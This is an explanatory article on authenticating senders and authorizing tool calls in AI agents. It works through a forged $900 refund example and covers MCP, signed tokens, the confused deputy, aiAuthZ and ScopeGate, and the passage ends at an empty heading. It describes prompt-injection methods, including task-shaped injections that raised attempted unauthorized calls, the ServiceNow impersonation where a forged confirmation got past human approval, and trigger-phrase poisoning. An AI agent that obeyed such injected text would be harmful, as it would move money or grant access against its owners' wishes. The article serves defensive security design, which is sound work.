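# Identity and authority in AI agent systems that receive untrusted input

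## How a message becomes an action in an agent system

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email or issuing refunds. A model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). If the model has tools, a sentence in its input can lead it to transfer money out of an account.

An agent typically holds its owner's permissions while reading text from many people, including strangers. Anyone who controls some of that text can claim to be the owner, or can try to steer the agent's actions without making any such claim. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reduces the safety of any action to two questions: who is asking, and is that caller allowed to do this? Computer security researchers had worked out most of the relevant concepts decades before language models existed, but much of the literature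 applying them to agents consists of 2026 preprints. Several of these, including Kodathala's, have a single author testing his own design.

### A refund request, step by step

Omar owns an online shop. Its support agent reads the shop's inbox and can call a tool, issue_refund(order, amount, destination). Ann, a customer, writes to ask for her money back because her $40 kettle, order 1182, arrived broken. An attacker also writes, saying that Omar has approved a $900 refund on order 1182 and giving an account number to send it to.

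Either email passes through the same steps on its way to becoming a payment.

1. The sender writes the message. He chooses the body, and he also chooses the display name, the subject line and any user ID or role he cares to mention. All of these are request fields, values that the sender sets freely, so the attacker can call himself "Omar (owner)" at no cost.
2. A channel carries it: email, a chat app, a form on the shop's website. The channel may add facts that the sender did not type, such as the account that posted a chat message. These vary a lot in worth. A login on the shop's site is decent evidence that Ann is Ann, and the "From" line of an email is poor evidence of anything.
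3. A gateway, meaning a program on the path of requests that checks them, decides whether to accept the message and whose identity to attach to it. OpenClaw, a system that lets people reach an agent through chat apps, is a working example. According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation, most of its chat channels answer an unknown direct-message sender with a pairing code and leave the message unprocessed, though a few workspace channels trust anyone who belongs to the workspace. Kodathala's gateway checks a cryptographic signature on every message and binds the session to the verified sender. The body goes through as the sender wrote it.
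4. The runtime, the program that operates the agent, places the message in the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces output. Omar's standing instructions are in there as well, along with order records, earlier messages and whatever the agent has looked up. This is the attacker's widest opening. Kodathala assumes an adversary who can write into retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, shared channels and messages from other agents.
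5. The model emits a tool call: the name of a tool and a value for each argument.
6. An enforcement point lets the call through or stops it before anything happens in the world. If nobody built one, the runtime simply executes the call.
7. The outside service, here a payment provider, receives the call together with the shop's own key, and pays. Its reply goes back into the context. If the reply quotes text that an outsider wrote (a customer's note on the order, say), the attacker has another place to write.

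The first four steps make up the incoming path, where the system has to determine who sent the message. The remaining steps make up the tool path, where it has to determine whether a call may run. An attacker writes text directly on the incoming path, but mostly acts indirectly on the tool path, by getting the model to fill in the arguments he wants. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), another single-author preprint about the author's own security control, describes an adversary who "controls content, not code", meaning he can influence what the model proposes but cannot edit the tools, the framework or the rules.

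A check on one path cannot replace a check on the other. Even if the system knows exactly who sent a message, it still needs to check whether $900 is a reasonable refund for a $40 kettle. A rule that caps refunds at the price of the order would allow a $40 refund whether Ann or a stranger asked for it.

### What the tool call contains

Many agents now make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024. If the attacker's email deceived the model, the core of the resulting MCP request would look like this:

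```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "1182",
                          "amount": 900,
                          "destination": "acct_7731"}}}
```

Neither Omar nor Ann nor the attacker appears in it. A full request under the protocol's July 2026 revision also carries a protocol version and information about the client, but in the example published with the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client information is an application's name and version number. The protocol handles proof of who is asking through separate authorization rules, modeled on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons on the web.

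MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools or data, on the same machine or across the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling the user's authorization decisions. It also says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that the payment server receives an order, an amount and a destination without the email that produced them, so it cannot detect that the approval was forged.

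The July 2026 revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues an explicit handle, such as a basket_id, which the model passes back later as an ordinary argument. The protocol's developers like this arrangement because handles are visible to the model, which can combine them across tools. But a handle in the context is also one more value that hostile text might get the model to swap, so where ownership matters, the server still has to check whose basket it is.

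### Authentication, authorization and signed tokens

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder picture every protected object behind a wall with one door and a guard. The guard authenticates visitors, which means verifying the identity of the person making a request, by checking that something the visitor has matches something he knows. He also needs a way to know which visitors are authorized to enter. Authorizing means granting a principal access to something, and a principal is any entity the system gives permissions to.

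Authentication and authorization are separate, though people often confuse them. In the refund example, Ann can authenticate successfully and still have no right to a $900 refund. Omar has that right, which is why the attacker uses his name.

Systems usually attach permissions to roles so that nobody has to list them for each person. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his flights. Kodathala's gateway has four roles: owner, member, guest and system. In the shop, Omar would be an owner and Ann something like a guest.

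Programs rely on credentials to prove identity, which the writer of a message cannot simply type. A common form is the signed token, a short record with a signature computed from a secret key. Changing the record without the key makes the signature invalid. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), for example, the record identifies the agent and its user, describes the task, and states the permission's scope and duration. The system signs the record with the owner's private key after a biometric check confirms that the person at the device is the owner.

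The signature guarantees only that nobody has tampered with the token. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) distinguishes this integrity protection from the token's claims about task and resource, which restrict the agent's authority. A genuine, unaltered token that contains the claim "may issue refunds" would let the $900 refund through.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows the writer's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker can send the text directly to the agent or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in something the agent will fetch later. In a threat analysis of OpenClaw, the Cloud Security Alliance describes crafted messages sent over WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord, some with hidden or encoded instructions, and blames the model's inability to distinguish user instructions from malicious ones.

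"Inability" is probably too strong, since models do refuse many such attempts, and how well they can tell the difference is still disputed. The model receives its context as one sequence of text. Labels can mark who each part came from, but the labels are also input that the model has to interpret, and nothing enforces them the way a file system enforces permissions.

A model can be more likely to follow an injection that looks like part of the user's task. Mellafe Zuvic reports on a companion benchmark that compared a crude injection with one that requests the same dangerous action but presents it as a step the task requires. The model mistral-large attempted the unauthorized call in 2.7% of 74 paired trials with the crude wording and 45.9% with the task-shaped wording. The trials ran in a sandbox, so these figures measure attempted calls, not completed thefts. In the shop example, the attacker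 would probably do better to present the injection as a routine step in closing the ticket for order 1182.

Whether verifying identity exposes the attacker also depends on how his email reaches the model. If the email arrives as a request in its own right, the attacker is an impostor, and a gateway that verifies senders can catch him. But if Omar, properly logged in, tells the agent to go through the inbox and settle the refund requests, the request comes from Omar. The agent reads the attacker's email as material while following Omar's instruction, so verifying Omar's identity doesn't expose it.

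### The confused deputy

The standard account of this kind of failure, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), long predates language models. It tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a license to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

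Hardy then has trouble finding anyone to blame. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers could not have excluded SYSX by name, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access to the directory might want output in it. A special check for BILL would leave every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy says the code had been correct and became wrong on the day the compiler got its license. From then on, the compiler acted on authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using to open a given file.

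In general, a confused deputy is a program with its own authority that lets a less privileged party name the thing it acts on, and then acts under a check that considers only the program. The support agent fits this description closely. The shop's payment key corresponds to the compiler's license, and the attacker's account number corresponds to the name BILL. The payment provider checks the key, finds it valid, and pays.

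An agent is worse off than Hardy's compiler in one respect, because text in its context can influence which tool the model calls as well as every argument. The compiler's user could choose only the name it received, and the compiler always did the same thing with that name. Mellafe Zuvic writes that when a runtime checks only that the tool exists and the arguments have the right types, the model supplies both the action and the evidence that somebody authorized it.

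*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the condition that made the accident possible ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user." For example, a Unix program opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the permissions the program already has. The support agent has ambient authority over the shop's money in the same sense, because it only has to name an order, an amount and a destination to move that money.

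Hardy proposed that, instead of a bare name, the user give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies the output file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no such reference to give. (Capability gating, the practice of deciding in advance which tools an agent can call, uses the word in a largely unrelated sense.) In the shop example, the agent handling Ann's complaint might hold a reference that lets it refund up to $40 on order 1182 to the card that paid for it. The agent would not supply a destination for the refund, so the attacker's email could not change where the money goes.

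### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper appear in nearly all later work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. An agent that answers questions about delivery times should not be able to issue refunds, and one that issues refunds probably doesn't need to choose where the money goes. The principle limits the damage from mistakes but does not prevent them.

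Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Checking authority only when Ann's conversation opens is not enough, because the dangerous call may come twenty messages later. The paper also advises caution about systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

Hardy's operating system did check the compiler's request to open BILL, though. It correctly determined that the compiler could write there, but it needed to check whether the user could. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that complete mediation also depends on a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request, which is the hard part for an agent. The runtime makes the $900 call with the shop's key, but the model composed the call after reading a stranger's email that invokes Omar, so it is unclear which of them is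 the source.

Designers of agent systems have given four main answers to the problem this creates.

- Take identity and role only from verified credentials, so that no wording in a message can change who the system thinks is asking.
- Treat every tool call as a proposal from an untrusted model, and have a separate program check it, argument values included, against rules that the model cannot alter.
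- Train and instruct the model to judge for itself who has authority over it and how much weight each piece of text deserves.
- Tie authority to the task the user actually set and to the origin of each piece of data, so that an account number from a stranger's email cannot become the destination of a payment.

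## The case for taking identity only from credentials

Evidence helps identify a sender only if the real person is more likely to produce it than an impostor is. The words "this is Omar, the owner" fail that test because an impostor can write them as easily as Omar can. An impostor may even be more likely to write them, since Omar has little reason to introduce himself to his own support agent. A structured field such as `"role": "owner"` or `"approved": true` is no better, even though it looks more official, because the sender still chose the value.

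On this view, a gateway should not trust any user ID, role or approval that a message claims. It should verify a credential, then look up the role of whoever the credential identifies in its own records. It can still read a claimed user ID to know whose key to use for the check, but the ID has no effect on permissions until the check succeeds.

Approvals need the same treatment, because an approval is something a person does. If Omar approved a $900 refund, he did it while logged in somewhere, so the gateway can check for a record of the approval instead of relying on an email about it.

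A careful model might flag the $900 email because the refund would go to an account the shop has never seen. But if the attacker makes his request ordinary enough, nothing in the text distinguishes him from Omar, so even a better model couldn't tell them apart. A cryptographic signature adds the missing information. HMAC-SHA256, for example, computes a 256-bit tag from a message and a secret key, and someone without the key who guesses the tag has one chance in 2^256 of being right.

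### Checking a signed token

The most common credential on the web is the signed access token. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, an internet standard, sets out what such a token contains and how a server must check it. A token for Omar might look like this, with short names in place of the usual web addresses:

```json
{"typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256"}

{"iss": "shop-login",
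 "sub": "user-001",
 "aud": "refund-server",
 "client_id": "support-agent",
 "iat": 1791331200,
 "exp": 1791331800,
 "jti": "a91f"}
```

The top line is a header that gives the token's type and signing algorithm. The claims below it show who issued the token (iss), whom it is about (sub), which server should accept it (aud), which application requested it, when it was issued and expires, and its serial number. A signature covering both parts comes last. Bertocci requires the receiving server to make five checks on an unencrypted token.

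| Check | What the server requires | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The header marks this as an access token | Pass off a login token, which has a very similar layout, as permission to use the server |
| Issuer | "iss" exactly matches the expected login service | Run his own login service and issue himself a token for Omar |
| Audience | "aud" includes this server | Reuse a token that Omar gave to some other service |
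| Signature | The signature verifies under the login service's keys | Write the whole token himself |
| Expiry | The current time is before "exp", give or take a few minutes | Use a token from an old log file forever |

Until the server verifies a token's signature, the token is untrusted text, and its claims have no more authority than any other field in the request. The server must therefore reject any token whose header gives the algorithm as "none", because accepting it would let an attacker decide whether the server checks the signature.

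The audience check is easy to forget because a token can be valid in every other respect. Suppose Omar uses a discount-code service that the attacker runs and that relies on the same login service as the refund server. Omar's token for the discount service is genuine and unexpired, and it identifies Omar. If the refund server doesn't check which service the token was issued for, the attacker can present it there and act as Omar.

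Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) closes this hole for servers that follow it. A client must name the server it wants to reach when it requests a token and attach the token to every HTTP request, and the server must confirm that the token was meant for it. However, authorization is optional in the protocol, and servers that run on the same machine as the client and communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. A server can therefore conform to the protocol without checking anyone's identity. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), a vendor's blog post about the same revision, adds that agent identity and per-request authorization remain outside the specification, so whoever runs the server has to supply them.

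Tokens can also carry roles, as Bertocci's standard allows. A role in a verified token is much better evidence than a role in an email, because the login service put it there. But the role can become outdated before the token expires. In the standard's own example, the token expires about 245 days after it is issued. If Omar dismissed an employee the day after she received a token like that, she could keep presenting herself as staff for eight months. The login service could issue short-lived tokens instead, or the gateway could look up the role in its own records at each request. The lookup requires a database query, but a role change takes effect as soon as somebody edits the record.

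A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the login service chose the signed values sensibly. Bertocci warns about services that let an application register under an identifier of its own choosing and then copy that identifier into "sub". A malicious application could register under the identifier of a highly privileged user, and the service would sign a token that identifies the application as that user.

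### Identity headers

The program that needs to know the user's identity often never sees the token. A reverse proxy, a server that receives requests for the programs behind it, handles the login and adds a header such as "X-User: omar" to each request it forwards. *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field* (Campbell and Bishop, 2023) defines headers of this kind for proxies that identify clients by certificate.

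Anyone can put a header on a request. If an attacker sends "X-User: omar" and the proxy passes it along, the program behind the proxy can't distinguish that header from one the proxy wrote. So the proxy has to delete or overwrite any identity header that arrives from outside. A feature request for the Envoy proxy, reproduced on Good First Issue, cites Campbell and Bishop's document as requiring this for certificate headers.

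OpenClaw has a mode that works this way. Its *Trusted proxy* page warns that the mode delegates authentication entirely to the proxy and that a misconfiguration can expose the gateway. OpenClaw Lab's copy of the page, *Trusted Proxy Auth*, advises operators against using the mode if, for example, any network path bypasses the proxy or they are unsure whether the proxy strips forwarded headers. These conditions depend on the whole deployment, so the gateway can't easily verify them.

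OpenClaw itself mishandled a related header, X-Forwarded-For, which lists network addresses. Each proxy can add the address it received the request from. Suppose an attacker at 203.0.113.9 sends a request that already contains "X-Forwarded-For: 127.0.0.1", the address a machine uses to refer to itself. A proxy that appends will forward "127.0.0.1, 203.0.113.9". According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph*, when a request came through a trusted proxy, OpenClaw took the leftmost address as the client's, which here is the address the attacker supplied. OpenClaw used that address in limiting login attempts and in deciding whether a client was local. According to the advisory, the flaw is less severe because OpenClaw's documentation already told operators to have their proxies overwrite the header. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in February 2026.

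### The ServiceNow flaw

A much more serious case involved ServiceNow, whose software large organizations use to run IT support and other internal processes. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee. He explains how this worked in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from outside platforms such as Slack. Each integration can authenticate with a fixed secret. The secret identifies only the integration, so a feature called auto-linking matches the person typing to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added integrations for AI agents, it shipped them with the same secret for every customer. It also set auto-linking to accept an email address from a field in the request, with no second factor.

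AppOmni rates the risk from impersonation alone as relatively minimal. An attacker could message human support staff under a colleague's name, perhaps asking them to create an account, but the replies went to an address he didn't control. The AI agents made the risk severe, because ServiceNow had shipped an example agent that could create records in any table and had the same identifier at every customer. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create a new user and then give that user the administrator role.

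The agent was supposed to have human supervision, and it asked for confirmation before each of the two actions. Costello never saw the questions, because they went to the same address as the other replies, but he waited eight to ten seconds and sent a confirmation anyway. It arrived over the same channel under the same false identity, and the agent went ahead. A confirmation step adds very little protection if whoever forged the request can also forge the approval.

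The model carried out a plain instruction from someone the platform had already identified as an administrator. No prompt injection was involved, and training the model to resist manipulation would probably not have helped, since nothing in its input indicated a problem.

ServiceNow confirmed in the public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The record credits Costello but doesn't mention the shared secret or the email matching. The evidence for those details comes from AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow. ServiceNow itself assigned the severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, gives no independent assessment. On October 30, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts.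 It told CyberScoop, for *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before then.

The record classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits the overpowered example agent better than it fits the identity check. ServiceNow's immediate fix followed both lines: it replaced the secrets and removed the agent. AppOmni considers this a repair of one instance, because customers can build the same arrangement themselves, and recommends requiring a second factor whenever the system links an outside person to an account. (Changing the setting isn't sufficient, apparently. The linking script also has to run the challenge.)

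ServiceNow checked a credential on these requests, but that credential authenticated the integration. The platform then applied the permissions of a user identified only by a request field. A rule that only requires systems to verify a credential is therefore too weak. The credential must also identify the principal whose permissions the system is about to use.

### How aiAuthZ ties a message to a person

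Kodathala builds that stronger rule into aiAuthZ. Every user gets a secret key at enrolment and has one of the four roles. The agent runtime has a separate service token that represents only the runtime. The runtime can therefore prove that it is the shop's support agent, but it can't declare that Omar is asking.

A user's software signs every message he sends:

```text
tag = HMAC-SHA256(user_key,
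        canonical_json(user_id, session_id,
                       SHA-256(content), nonce, timestamp))
```

Hashing the content ties the tag to the exact words of the message, and the session identifier ties it to one conversation. The nonce is a random value that the sender uses once, and the timestamp limits how long the message stays valid. Canonical JSON writes the fields in a fixed format, with sorted keys and no extra whitespace, so the user's software and the gateway compute the tag over identical bytes.

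The gateway then makes three checks, and gives a specific reason if any of them fails.

1. The timestamp must fall within a window, 300 seconds by default.
2. The gateway recomputes the tag with its own copy of the user's key and compares the two. It takes the same time over the comparison whether they differ early or late, so an attacker can't learn the correct tag piece by piece from response times.
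3. The nonce must be new. The gateway records it in a shared store with a single operation that succeeds only if the nonce isn't already there. If looking and recording were separate steps, two copies arriving together could both look, find nothing, and get through.

The gateway needs to check both the nonce and the timestamp. If it checked only the timestamp, an attacker could resend a captured message freely for several minutes. Checking only the nonce would require the gateway to store every nonce it had ever seen. When it checks both, it can delete a nonce once the matching timestamp is too old to pass.

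The gateway binds each session to the sender of its first verified message and rejects anyone else who submits to that session. Each verified message becomes the session's active message for a limited time, and every tool call must include the active message's identifier. The gateway uses that identifier to find the user, looks up the user's role, and applies the policy.

Signing each message, as aiAuthZ does, is more demanding than using an ordinary access token. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them and can accompany any request, so someone who copies one can write new requests until it expires. The tag on a signed aiAuthZ message is valid only once, for the exact words of that message in that session.

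### Three attacks on the refund

Suppose Omar's shop adopts this design and lets only the owner call issue_refund. The attacker has opened a customer account, which gives him his own key and the guest role.

The attacker, a guest, signs a message with his own key and writes "role: owner" in it. The signature is valid, and the gateway correctly identifies him as the sender. The role in the text has no effect, because when the model proposes the refund, the gateway looks up his role and refuses. If he enters Omar's user ID instead, the gateway recomputes the tag with Omar's key, and the result doesn't match the tag on the message.

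Next he gets hold of a message that Omar really signed, "Refund $40 on order 1182," and resends it, hoping for a second payment. The gateway rejects it because it has already recorded that nonce. He can't substitute a fresh nonce, because the nonce is one of the signed fields and changing it would invalidate the signature. Moving the timestamp forward or changing $40 to $900 would also invalidate it.

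Finally, the attacker learns the identifier of Omar's session and sends his own properly signed message into it. The gateway refuses the message because the session belongs to Omar. If he instead stays in his own session and gets the agent to attach the identifier of Omar's latest message to a refund call, the gateway denies the call because that identifier doesn't match the active message in the attacker's session.

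The quoted identifier ties a call to a person and a time, but not to what the person asked for. While Omar's message is active, any call in his session runs with Omar's permissions, including one the model makes because of a stranger's email in the inbox. Kodathala acknowledges this. He calls identity binding decisive when the attacker and the active user are different principals, and relies on rules about arguments and rates in the other case. In his run on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, a list of known payees was responsible for all the blocking.

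### The ablation on nine incidents

Kodathala tested what identity contributes by comparing his design with two reduced versions on nine scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers attacked live agents for two weeks. He had judged nine of its eleven case studies to be within the gateway's scope, seven as failures of identity or authorization and two as resource exhaustion.

| Configuration | Scenarios blocked |
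|---|---|
| Identity binding with role and argument rules | 9 of 9 |
| Argument rules alone | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens alone | 0 of 9 |

The argument-only version follows the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks each tool call against a policy without authenticating the user behind each message. The delegation version follows the Agent Identity Protocol, whose tokens record who granted authority to whom. Kodathala reimplemented the policy logic of each system without running either one, and he calls the result an ablation of components, not a benchmark of the originals. He attributes the zero to a mismatch of scope, since a delegation protocol is meant to work alongside a policy engine. The table is therefore not a fair ranking of the two products.

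His explanation of the five scenarios that argument rules missed is the useful part. In each, the attacker uses a tool the owner legitimately needs, such as a shell, with arguments that look harmless. A policy based only on the action must either allow the tool for everybody, including the attacker, or forbid it for everybody, including the owner. The shop has the same problem with a $40 refund on order 1182, which is proper if Omar asks for it.

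This result hardly needs an experiment, though, because a system that ignores the sender cannot treat two requests differently if they differ only in who sent them. The count of five does suggest that such cases are common among documented failures, but that evidence comes from one corpus, sorted by one author.

The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, argument rules plus an ordinary verified login. A gateway that checked Omar's access token once per session and looked up his role would presumably tell an owner from a non-owner in those five scenarios too. So the ablation supports verifying identity in some way, but doesn't really test whether signing every message is worth the extra trouble.

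Kodathala tested a denial on a running system. He installed the gateway on a virtual machine beside a real copy of OpenClaw, had a non-owner sign a message, and sent a shell command through. The gateway refused it and returned the reason role_not_in_allowlist:member. He understandably didn't run the full destructive attack on an unprotected machine. The test shows that the components work together, but it didn't include an attacker trying to bypass them.

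### Enrolment, stolen keys and shared records

The design assumes that every user already has a key, delivered by a separate, safe route. Somebody has to decide at the start that this key belongs to Omar. If the shop's enrolment page accepts an email address as proof, the ServiceNow flaw recurs at enrolment. But enrolment happens rarely, so an organization can be strict about it, requiring an existing login and a second factor, or enrolling people in person. An attacker then has to get past that one careful procedure, whereas before he could try to impersonate a user with every message.

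That works for Omar and his staff, but Ann has only emailed a shop about a kettle and has never enrolled in anything. Kodathala allows a designated system identity to count as a user, so the shop's mail software could sign incoming email under an identity with very few permissions. This seems safe, but it doesn't identify Ann. The shop still needs either a login on its website or rules that make a mistake about her identity harmless, such as refunding only to the card that paid.

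Chat apps raise a similar difficulty because the signature travels in headers beside the message, and WhatsApp does not compute one for its users. Kodathala supplies a software kit that signs messages on the sender's side, which suits a custom application. If an operator instead puts a bridge between WhatsApp and the gateway and stores everyone's keys in it, a valid signature shows only that the bridge attributed the message to Omar, and that attribution is no more reliable than his chat account.

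An attacker who steals Omar's key can sign new messages with fresh nonces and correct timestamps, and every check will pass. Kodathala explicitly assumes that keys stay secret. Access tokens have the same weakness, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the server. The remedy there is to issue tokens that expire quickly, but a long-lived user key lacks this protection unless the operator replaces it regularly. However, the key stays with the user when he sends a message, whereas a bearer token goes out with every request and can end up in a server's logs. Per-message signing is therefore stronger against eavesdropping and leaky logs, but quite possibly weaker against malware on Omar's laptop.

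HMAC is also symmetric, so the gateway checks a tag by computing it with the same key the sender used. If Omar later denies asking for a $900 refund, the gateway's operator can show a valid tag, but an outside arbitrator has no reason to accept it as proof, because the operator could have produced it. The receipts that aiAuthZ issues for accepted messages have the same limitation.

aiAuthZ has no remedy for this at present. Kodathala suggests an extension for operators who need one, in which each user would sign with a private key and the gateway would hold only the public half. He names two costs, slower messages and the management of keys. The delay would hardly matter, given that the model calls in his own tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. Key handling is a real burden, since every user would need a private key that stays on his own devices and some way to recover when he loses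 one. There is a security benefit besides settling disputes, too. A thief who copied a table of public keys couldn't impersonate anyone with it, while the symmetric design has to guard a store of working keys, which aiAuthZ encrypts under a master key on the gateway itself. Bertocci recommends the asymmetric kind of signature for access tokens, mainly because it makes life easier for the servers that check them.

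The last weakness arises in deployment. A busy gateway runs as several processes, and the single-use rule holds only if they all check the same record of nonces. aiAuthZ normally uses a shared store, but it includes a substitute for single-machine development that keeps a separate record in each process. If an operator uses that substitute on a gateway with four processes, an attacker can send Omar's message to each one within the 300 seconds, and the gateway will accept it four times. The mistake is easy to miss because each process still rejects the repeats in its own record. Kodathala's instruction is to share the store, and an operator can test for the mistake by sending the same signed message to two processes and checking that one of them rejects it.

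## The case for treating the model's output as a proposal

Even when every identity check passes, the gateway can't determine whether a $900 refund proposed in Omar's session came from Omar's request, a model error, or instructions in the attacker's email.

If the shop lets the model decide from the email whether Omar really approved the refund, and issue it if the model concludes that he did, anyone who can steer the model's judgment can release the money. The attacker can try to steer it because the model reads the text he writes. Even if the model resists 99 attempts in 100, he can keep sending emails until one works.

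The alternative is to treat the tool call only as a proposal. A separate program, which never reads the email, checks the call against rules written beforehand and then runs or refuses it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore puts the runtime and the tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, as an untrusted parser and planner.

The argument also holds without prompt injection. An attacker could poison a model in training so that a trigger phrase produces an action the attacker chose. Mellafe Zuvic points out that the result is the same kind of tool call, and the same rules stop it. The argument also applies to honest mistakes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. Its entry on agents with too much power, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers damaging actions whatever made the model malfunction, including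 hallucination.

### Capability gating and per-call authorization

Most agent systems already restrict the model by capability gating, in which the developer decides in advance which tools the agent can call. This is worth doing. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that only needs to summarize email but has a mailbox plug-in that can also send it. A hostile message could get the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A plug-in that can only read mail would prevent the assistant from forwarding it.

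The support agent, however, needs issue_refund. Capability gating only controls which tools an agent can call, so once issue_refund is on the agent's list, it can't block a particular refund. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells developers to assume that an agent can do anything its entitlements allow. The shop should therefore assume that the agent can refund any amount, on any order, to any account.

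Runtimes usually check the arguments against a schema as well. For issue_refund it might amount to this:

```json
{"order": "string", "amount": "number", "destination": "string"}
```

The attacker's call passes the schema check because "1182" and "acct_7731" are strings and 900 is a number. It would still pass if a stricter schema required the destination to look like an account number, because acct_7731 is one. No type can express the fact that this account belongs to the attacker.

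Per-call authorization fills this gap by deciding, before each call runs, whether these argument values are acceptable for this principal.

### ScopeGate, stage by stage

ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic published in June 2026, is a small program of this kind. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and some trusted context, and returns ALLOW or DENY with a reason. No model takes part in the decision. In the terms of his algorithm, Omar's policy for refunds might look like this:

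```json
{"issue_refund": {
   "allowedArgs": {"destination": ["original_card"]},
   "money": true, "amountField": "amount", "ceiling": 200,
   "sideEffecting": true, "needsIdempotency": true}}
```

Here "original_card" tells the payment provider to use whichever card paid for the order. ScopeGate then works through five stages.

1. **Tool scope.** The policy must list the tool. A misspelled name, or a tool the agent discovered along the way, gets a denial.
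2. **Allowed argument values.** If the policy has a list of values for an argument, the value in the call must be on it.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite real number between zero and the ceiling.
4. **Idempotency key.** This is a label for a single operation, so that a payment service which receives the same label twice pays once. The key has to come from the trusted context, not from the model. Its purpose is to stop a replayed call, or an agent stuck in a loop, from paying the same refund repeatedly.
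5. **Default deny.** Only a call that has passed every earlier stage runs.

An error at any point also produces a denial. Otherwise an attacker could get a call through by sending something that crashes the check.

Ann's proper refund and the attacker's would go like this:

| Stage | $40 to original_card | $900 to acct_7731 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool scope | Passes | Passes |
| Allowed argument values | Passes | Fails: destination not on the list |
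| Money ceiling | Passes, 40 is below 200 | Not reached (900 would fail) |
| Idempotency key | Passes, key present | Not reached |
| Decision | ALLOW | DENY |

The attacker's claim that Omar approved the refund has no effect, because ScopeGate never receives it. But suppose the attacker buys a $40 kettle and persuades the agent to refund $150 to his own card. That call passes every stage, because the ceiling is set per tool rather than per order and the published algorithm doesn't look up what the customer paid. Omar would have to add a rule limiting refunds to the amount paid, or enforce that limit in the payment server.

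The algorithm has another gap that an operator could easily miss. It denies any tool missing from the policy but doesn't constrain arguments missing from it. If Omar forgets to list the permitted destinations, the attacker can have up to $200 sent anywhere.

The algorithm also doesn't check who is asking. Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorization as depending on the principal, but his algorithm takes only the idempotency key from the context. Omar and a stranger therefore get the same answer unless the operator loads a different policy for each. Kodathala found the same weakness in argument rules used alone.

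### Why the model must not write the rules

ScopeGate compares the proposed destination against a list that the model must have no way to write to. An injection can then change the destination from original_card to acct_7731 without changing the list. If the model could add entries, the email that corrupted the call could also get acct_7731 added to the list, and the check would approve it.

Mellafe Zuvic concludes that no part of the policy may come from model output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. This rules out using a model to draft the policy offline, fill it in at the start of a session, or refresh it later.

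The indirect route is easier to overlook. Suppose the shop has a second agent that reads invoices and maintains the list of supplier accounts. The attacker sends an invoice with new bank details on Monday, and the agent updates the list. When he requests a payment on Thursday, the gate works as designed and allows it because his account is on the list.

Under the strict rule, however, a person has to enter every new supplier and the policy can't change during a conversation, so some legitimate payments will have to wait. Some designers accept less certainty in exchange for flexibility. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) mentions AgentGuardian, which learns its access rules from records of agents' past actions. Whether a model can safely help write policy remains in dispute.

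### The audit of three frameworks

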